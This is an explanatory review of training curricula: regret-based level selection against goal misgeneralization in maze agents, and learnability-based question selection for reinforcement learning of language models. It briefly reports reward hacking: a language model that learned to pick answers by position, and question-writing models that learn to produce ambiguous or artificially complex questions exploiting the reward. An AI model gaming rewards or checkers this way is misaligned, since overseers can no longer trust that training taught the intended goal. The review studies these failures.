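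The reward correctly favoured the coin. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish this failure from cases where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model deliberately trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A learned to choose by position.

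*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* investigates whether regret-based curricula can prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. In its main example, the student controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a student that heads for the corner earns almost as much as one that heads for the cheese. The two can be distinguished only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In such a maze, called a *separating level*, a student can pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one.

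An agent with the wrong goal may do more harm if it is more capable. Better training could therefore increase the harm if it improves the agent's skills without correcting its goal.

### Why average return can tolerate the wrong goal

Suppose 1% of training mazes are separating levels and returns lie between 0 and 1. A student that always takes the shortest route to the corner is optimal on the other 99%. Even if its return on every separating level is 0, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible.

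Real training is imperfect. If it guarantees only an average return within ε of the best, and the share of separating levels is at most ε, the corner-seeking student satisfies that guarantee. But the mazes may be different after training. If every new maze is a separating level where heading for the corner gives a return 0.9 below the best, the student's average return is also 0.9 below the best.

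This theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will produce it. Which goal a student learns also depends on what its network learns most easily, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

The corner-seeking student's regret on a separating level is 0.9 whether such levels make up 10% of random mazes or 0.001%. A generator that maximises regret can therefore choose a separating level every time, even if such levels are rare.

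The proof is short. The student sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that minimum, then for any mixture of levels the student may meet later:

average regret ≤ highest regret on any level ≤ ε

Conversely, a policy that is within ε of optimal under every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

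This result assumes that the generator always finds the levels with the highest true regret. If its choices can fall short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound weakens to ε + η. If a bad score keeps every separating level out of training, the corner-seeking student has no regret on the levels it trains on and 0.9 on the excluded ones, so η is at least 0.9 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

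The result also requires that the levels available to the generator include separating levels, and that the reward is correct on them. The second condition could fail in practice, because designers are most likely to overlook rare cases when they write a reward.

The guarantee is weaker still when the student can't see the whole level, because the bound grows by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the irreducible regret of the levels the student meets later. If the generator can also choose the T-mazes from the previous section, where guessing leaves a regret of 1, that difference is 1 for fully visible cheese mazes. The student could then ignore the cheese and still satisfy the minimax-regret objective. To deal with this, the paper suggests more rounds of training, as Beukman and colleagues did.

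### Three environments and two estimates

The researchers built three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls and a limit of 128 steps per attempt. The student could see the whole grid, so irreducible regret can't explain any of the results.

| Environment | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Ordinary levels | Separating levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
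| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward of 1. A student that collects every key it can find behaves almost correctly when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

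The share of separating levels in the random supply ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL, and ran both regret-based methods with two estimates:

max-latest = highest return yet achieved on the level − average return in the latest attempts

oracle-latest = best possible return on the level − average return in the latest attempts

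Max-latest resembles MaxMC but replaces the critic's predictions with measured returns, so critic errors can't affect it. The oracle found the best possible return with a route-finding program. In Keys and Chests, the program checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. Even the oracle version only approximates true regret, because its second term comes from a limited number of attempts.

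In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. ACCEL could therefore create more separating levels by editing existing ones, but it needed random sampling to generate the originals.

### How rare the separating levels could be

The paper plots its results as curves, so the thresholds below are approximate. The comparison matched the number of training steps, with 200 million in the cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

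| Environment | Runs per setting | Share domain randomisation needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | About 10% | All learned the intended goal at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | About 1% | Most did better than domain randomisation at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | About 10% | ACCEL did best with the oracle, but worse than domain randomisation with max-latest |

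Students that had failed the main test still earned high returns on ordinary levels, so they did not fail for lack of skill. On separating levels in the cheese environments, they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

Regret-based training also failed when separating levels became rare enough, and the threshold depended on the method and the regret estimate. Robust PLR with max-latest was the least robust overall. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three environments at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. The settings imply that an ACCEL run in a cheese environment drew about 1.6 million random levels, assuming each parallel simulation had its own level, so only about 16 would have been separating levels at that share.

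ACCEL could turn a few separating levels into many because an edited copy of a separating level is usually also a separating level. One maze with the cheese away from the corner could lead to many others with different walls and starting points. When the researchers changed the edits to produce separating levels only as often as the random supply did, ACCEL became less robust. When the edits could place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the intended goal even though the random supply contained no separating levels. Without such edits, methods given a supply with no separating levels fail because they have none to train on, not because they estimate regret badly.

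In another test, the researchers placed the cheese only in a region around the corner during training and anywhere in the maze afterwards. Although the separating levels did not cover every case, regret-based methods sometimes still taught the student to find the cheese, while domain randomisation did not. Even in the standard version, however, some students trained with regret-based methods had blind spots when tested with the cheese in 122 positions.

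Regret-based runs in the cheese environments took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because they also had to play levels to score them. Training domain randomisation for longer did not always make up the difference. In Cheese on a Dish, it gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

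Choosing the levels with the lowest return did not help either. In Cheese in the Corner, this rule filled about 80% of the buffer with unsolvable mazes for most shares tested, whereas about 18% of random ordinary mazes are unsolvable. Students trained this way performed badly even on ordinary levels.

### How a bad estimate reversed the result

The effect of the estimate is clearest in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL was the most robust method with the oracle but did worse than random sampling with max-latest. The levels, the editing and the student were the same, so the difference came from how the best possible return was estimated.

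The paper's explanation is that a student rarely achieves a high return by chance on a level with few chests. Suppose a student that collects too many keys always opens one chest on a separating level before time runs out, when it could have opened three. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is 2, but max-latest is 1 − 1 = 0 because it has never opened more than one. If it opens three chests half the time and two otherwise on an ordinary level, true regret and max-latest are both 0.5. Max-latest therefore ranks the separating level below the ordinary one, even though the separating level has higher true regret.

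Neither ACCEL nor Robust PLR increased the share of separating levels in Keys and Chests when using max-latest. Errors in the estimate appear to have affected ACCEL more, probably because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it overrates. Editing let ACCEL multiply 16 useful levels, but it could multiply the wrong levels just as easily.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by contrast, reported in a footnote that true regret did not improve PLR in ordinary mazes. One possible reason is that many ordinary mazes teach much the same skill, so ranking them poorly does little harm. A poor ranking does much more harm when only a rare kind of level can correct the student, because the curriculum may miss that kind.

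The paper also suggests that minimax-regret training could become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable generator should be better at finding rare, high-regret situations. This follows if the generator maximises true regret, but a more capable generator that maximises an estimate could also be better at finding the estimate's errors, as ACCEL's results in Keys and Chests suggest.

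Still, max-latest helped protect against learning the wrong goal in the cheese environments. In Cheese in the Corner, students trained with it learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating, about a tenth of the share that domain randomisation needed. A mouse heading for the corner can reach the cheese by chance, and one success is enough for the max-latest estimate to reflect that a high return is possible. An imperfect estimate can therefore be worth using, even though the theorem covers only true regret.

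### What other scores might do with a rare separating level

The experiments did not include PVL, standard MaxMC or learnability, so the effect of these scores on goal misgeneralization can only be inferred. There is reason to worry about scores that favour levels the student already solves, and Rutherford and colleagues found that PVL and MaxMC favoured such levels in robot navigation.

Suppose a student heads for the corner in every maze and its critic always predicts a return of 0.9. A critic could plausibly make this mistake if nearly all its training mazes have the cheese in the corner, because it can then learn to predict success from the route to the corner, regardless of where the cheese is. The table gives each score's average over many attempts, using the formulas for a maze with one undiscounted reward.

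| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Max-latest | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes reached | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

PVL scores the mastered maze ten times as high as the separating level that the student sometimes solves. If 1% of levels are separating, a buffer of 4,096 random levels would contain about 41 of them. PLR with PVL would tend to replace these with mastered mazes, so the student could practise on fewer separating levels than under random sampling. It would then get little training that discourages heading for the corner, so its success rate on separating levels would stay low and PVL would keep ranking them low. The critic would also train on too few of them to correct its predictions.

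This outcome depends heavily on the critic. With an accurate critic, PVL would match learnability, and PLR would favour the separating level. SFL ranks levels by learnability without a critic, so it might work well if the student occasionally reaches the cheese. None of the four practical scores can identify the third maze, where the student has never reached the cheese.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the key mazes that Mead and colleagues used. Only a minority of random levels taught the necessary behaviour there too, and PLR with PVL did far worse than domain randomisation. This makes the feedback loop more plausible, but those agents failed to learn a skill rather than learning the wrong goal.

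### Which goal the student learns first

A student may head for the corner early in training even when separating levels are common. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of attempts and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Each change came with a sharp fall in average regret and a rise in a measure of the policy's complexity.

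The agent therefore first learned a simpler solution, heading for the corner, and eventually replaced it. A curriculum that rarely includes separating levels might leave a student at that first stage, because heading for the corner would already do well on nearly every level it practised.

How easily a student can notice each object also affects whether it learns the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the student's observations encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the researchers encoded each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Encoding the dish more often made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

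An early preference can also outlast the training that produced it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object as the goal. When the agents then chose between two objects, preferences for features of the first goal persisted, even for features the second goal lacked. A curriculum that finds separating levels late might therefore correct the student's behaviour in training without fully removing its earlier preference, although Brown and Young did not test adaptive curricula.

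## Language-model training: learnability estimated from a few sampled answers

Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model to reason. The model answers a maths or programming question, and a checker compares the answer with an answer key or runs tests on it. The model gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Each question is therefore a level with a single reward at the end, and p is the model's success rate on it. Researchers can rank questions by learnability, p(1 − p), as they rank mazes. But a language model takes much longer to write an answer than a simulated agent takes to play a maze, so they have to estimate p from very few attempts.

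### How LILO chooses questions

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, adapted SFL to language models. Their method, also called LILO, repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random pool of questions, usually four times as many as one training step needs.
2. The current model answers each question eight times.
3. LILO calculates the success rate and the learnability of each question.
4. The model trains on the quarter of the pool with the highest learnability, and LILO then draws a new pool.

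Foster and colleagues found that reusing a stored set of questions for many updates, as SFL does with levels, made language models overfit badly, so LILO chooses its questions again at every step.

A learnability estimate from eight attempts can take only five values (0, 0.11, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.25). It has the same sampling error as SFL's estimate and the same bias towards questions that score high by chance.

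The researchers tested LILO with three training algorithms and two small models. MATH contains 12,000 competition problems, GSM8K 8,000 grade-school problems, and ORZ57K a mixture of 57,000 questions. The last column shows how many times fewer training steps LILO needed to match the ordinary method's best accuracy.

| Algorithm | Model | Training questions | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, LILO | Reduction in steps |
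|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rho-Math-1B | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | Rho-Math-1B | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | Rho-Math-1B | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | Rho-Math-1B | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The gains are consistent but modest, and LILO reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of steps, because it samples extra answers at each step. With PPO, LILO raised the sampling time per step from 20 seconds to 80, while the training part of each step still took 200 seconds. On MATH, LILO matched ordinary PPO in about half the time but generated about 1.6 times as many answers. With VinePPO, LILO's extra sampling added only about 3% to the time per step, because VinePPO already samples hundreds of answers per question to estimate values during training.

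Learnable questions also became harder to find as the models improved. When VinePPO's training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95%, the researchers had to double the pool from four to eight times the number of questions needed.

### Why some questions give no gradient

In mazes, the argument for learnability depends on how much a student learns from failure. The argument is stronger for language models because several popular algorithms learn only by comparing answers to the same question. They have no critic. Instead, they sample a group of answers and compare each reward with the group's average:

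advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all are correct, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. In JaxNav, by contrast, the robot can still learn from a failed attempt.

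The average squared advantage in a group is exactly p(1 − p), with p measured in that group. In the example it is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. Foster and colleagues use this relationship to bound the improvement from one small update:

improvement ≤ (learning rate) × S × p(1 − p)

S measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its weights. The derivation is approximate and assumes that this sensitivity is uncorrelated with the advantages.

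Since this is an upper bound, low learnability implies little progress, but progress can also be small when learnability is high. The paper concludes that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement, which is stronger than the bound supports, especially as S can differ between questions.

The bound also changes for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single correct answer in a group of eight then has an advantage of 2.65 instead of 0.875, and the average squared advantage is 1 for every group with mixed results. Questions that the model always or never solves still give no gradient, but Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is no longer higher at a success rate of one half than at other intermediate rates.

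Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a different argument to reach the same preference for questions with a success rate p of one half. They model the answers to one question as a choice among a few correct and incorrect approaches, and find that GRPO's learning speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. Learning is fastest at one half because a model that is nearly certain of its approach changes little in one update, whether the approach is right or wrong.

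### What a question teaches about other questions

Both arguments describe progress on the question itself. As with mazes, two questions with the same success rate get the same score, even if one teaches a widely useful method and the other requires an obscure fact. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning.

The experiments suggest that the practice transfers to some extent. LILO improved accuracy on two collections of harder problems, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench, with both PPO and VinePPO and both sets of training questions. But it didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%.

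LILO still found many highly learnable questions for Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, but training on them barely improved test accuracy. The paper's possible explanations include overfitting, limited capacity, and forgetting old questions while learning new ones.

*Manifold Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that the most productive questions for training may not be the ones most relevant to the intended use. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead chooses questions by how much they are expected to improve the model. With Qwen2.5-3B, this did better over 100 training steps than PCL, which trains a second model to predict success rates and favours questions near 50%. The advantage could come from a better criterion for choosing questions or from more accurate predictions, since PCL's predictions may have been wrong.

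### When the checker makes mistakes

So far p has been the model's true success rate, but a curriculum sees only the checker's verdicts. A set of unit tests may pass faulty code, and an answer key may omit a valid form of the answer. Suppose the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. Then:

measured success rate = a + (1 − a − b)p

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, a question the model never solves appears to have a success rate of 0.2 and a learnability of 0.16, when both are 0. The differences in reward between the model's answers to that question come only from the checker's errors.

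Rad and colleagues calculated how such errors affect learning under GRPO. With J = 1 − a − b and q for the measured success rate:

learning speed ∝ J × [p(1 − p)]² / √(q(1 − q))

If the two error rates are equal, learning slows but is still fastest at p = 0.5. Unequal error rates change the value of p at which learning is fastest, because GRPO divides by the spread of the measured rewards. The table applies the formula to several checkers, with speeds shown as percentages of the highest speed possible with a perfect checker.

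| Checker errors | True p where learning is fastest | Speed there | True p where measured learnability is highest | Speed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% of wrong answers accepted, 10% of correct ones rejected | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 20% of wrong answers accepted | 0.53 | 82% | 0.38 | 70% |
| 40% of wrong answers accepted | 0.54 | 66% | 0.17 | 19% |
| 40% of correct answers rejected | 0.46 | 66% | 0.83 | 19% |

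Unequal errors barely change the success rate at which the model learns fastest, but they have a much larger effect on which questions look half-solved. If the checker accepts 40% of wrong answers, a curriculum that maximises measured learnability will choose questions that the model actually solves about one time in six. According to the formula, the model learns from these questions less than a third as fast as it could from better-chosen ones with the same checker.

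The researchers tested how checker errors affect learning, but they did not test this shift in difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem, and randomly reversed some of the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Test accuracy after training |
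|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was clearly positive and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. According to the theory, a model with a positive J takes longer but eventually does as well as it would with a perfect checker. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while large differences remained.

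### A mislabelled question that looks half-solved

The experiment reversed verdicts at random, but an error in an answer key affects every grading of that question in the same way. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the key lists 14 because its writer made a common arithmetic slip. The model makes the same slip in four of its eight answers, giving 14, and answers 12 in the other four.

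The measured success rate is 0.5 and the learnability is 0.25, the highest possible. The four wrong answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the four correct ones get −0.5, so training teaches the model to make the mistake. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts every answer of 14, so J is −1 for this question even if the checker is reliable on average.

As the model learns to answer 14, its measured success rate rises to 1 and the learnability falls to 0. The curriculum then drops the question as mastered, although the model's true success rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0. Sampling more answers would not reveal the error, because the measured rate accurately reflects how often the model's answers match the key.

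Learnability excludes some mislabelled questions. If the model never gives the wrong answer that the label marks as correct, its measured success rate p is 0 and LILO does not select the question. A rule that favours low success rates would prioritise it. Foster and colleagues report that the language model Kimi 1.5 was trained on questions sampled in proportion to 1 − p, which gives such a question the highest weight.

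Questions decided by chance can also score highly, as the coin-toss level can. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone has just flipped shows heads or tails. If the question stays in the dataset with a fixed answer, the model can at most memorise that answer.

### Predicting success rates from earlier answers

Dynamic sampling, a common way to avoid useless questions, has the model answer a large set of questions and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which wastes many answers. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the waste by sampling a few answers to each question first and generating the rest only for questions that look suitable. Other methods predict success rates from answers the model has already written during training.

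In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed MoPPS, which counts successes and failures for each question, starting both counts at 1. After two correct answers out of eight, the counts are 3 and 7, so the estimated success rate is 3/10. Older results gradually lose weight because the model keeps changing. To choose questions, MoPPS draws a random value from the range of success rates consistent with each question's counts, then takes the questions with values closest to 0.5. Questions with few past answers have a wide range, so MoPPS still tries some of them.

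The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the success rates measured afterwards. On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average test accuracy of 51.8% with MoPPS, 52.0% with dynamic sampling and 48.6% with random questions. MoPPS used 737,000 answers, a quarter as many as dynamic sampling. When the researchers measured success rates once before training and never updated them, accuracy deteriorated later in training.

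A rank correlation shows whether predictions put questions in the right order, but MoPPS has to select questions with success rates near 0.5. If every prediction were 0.3 too low, the order would be perfect but the choice of questions would be poor. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that MoPPS's predictions were off by about 0.40 on average in a test with Qwen3-0.6B. If the predictions for the chosen questions were close to 0.5, their measured success rates were typically near 0.1 or 0.9.

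Part of that error comes from the measurements. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the success rate measured from eight answers differs from 0.5 by 0.14 on average. The rest of the error may have a limited effect on training, since even one correct answer out of eight gives a gradient. This would explain how MoPPS can perform almost as well as dynamic sampling despite rough predictions.

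Zhu and colleagues' own method, KGPS, assumes that each question's success rate changes during training. It keeps an estimate of every success rate and a measure of its uncertainty, which it increases after each model update, with larger increases after larger updates. KGPS then ranks questions by their expected learnability over the range of plausible success rates. A question that seemed mastered long ago can therefore regain a high score as its old estimate becomes less certain. Zhu and colleagues report that KGPS had substantially smaller prediction errors than MoPPS. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KGPS was slightly more accurate than dynamic sampling and used 83% fewer answers.

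MoPPS and KGPS estimate each question's success rate separately, which is a weakness in large datasets where most questions have few past answers. To address this, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced GPS in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*. GPS is a small model that predicts a question's success rate from its text and the results on all other questions. They trained two language models on 40,300 maths problems and averaged accuracy over five test sets.

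| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Training time | Accuracy, 7B model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 54.9% | 16 hours | 65.5% | 40 hours |
| MoPPS | 55.4% | 17 hours | 65.9% | 42 hours |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 hours | 67.4% | 49 hours |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 hours | 67.0% | 77 hours |

GPS also predicted success rates better than MoPPS, although its predictions were less reliable on tasks unlike those it had trained on. Better predictions may not explain all of the gain, because GPS also selects for variety among questions, and removing that criterion made results much worse on a number puzzle.

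MoPPS beat random question selection by only about half a point here, compared with about three points in its original tests. Those tests used a smaller dataset, on which training with randomly selected questions collapsed, so part of the larger gain came from a weak baseline.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted success rates to decide how many answers to sample for each question, rather than which questions to use. All methods that rely on past answers have none at the start of training. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that they must first sample answers to learn which questions are useful, and many of those answers give no gradient.

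### Rewarding a model for writing questions

Some systems train one model to write questions for another model, the solver. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (Yilin Jiang, 2026) reports that R-Zero and Absolute Zero select or reward new questions based on p, the fraction of the solver's attempts that pass a check. If the reward is p(1 − p), it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the solver gets the question right half the time. An ambiguous question can also get the maximum reward. Suppose the writer asks how many days there are from Monday to Friday, which could mean four or five. If the solver gives each answer half the time and the check accepts only one, the reward is 0.25, although better reasoning can't reveal which meaning the writer intended. A trained writer can learn to produce more such questions, much as a maze generator can learn to exploit a faulty regret estimate. Jiang cites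 an experiment in which a writer rewarded only according to the solver's pass rate came to produce artificially complex problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* avoids the estimate by rewarding the writer for the solver's measured improvement on a set of hard problems. This worked better than learnability rewards, which tended to make training unstable and the questions less varied.
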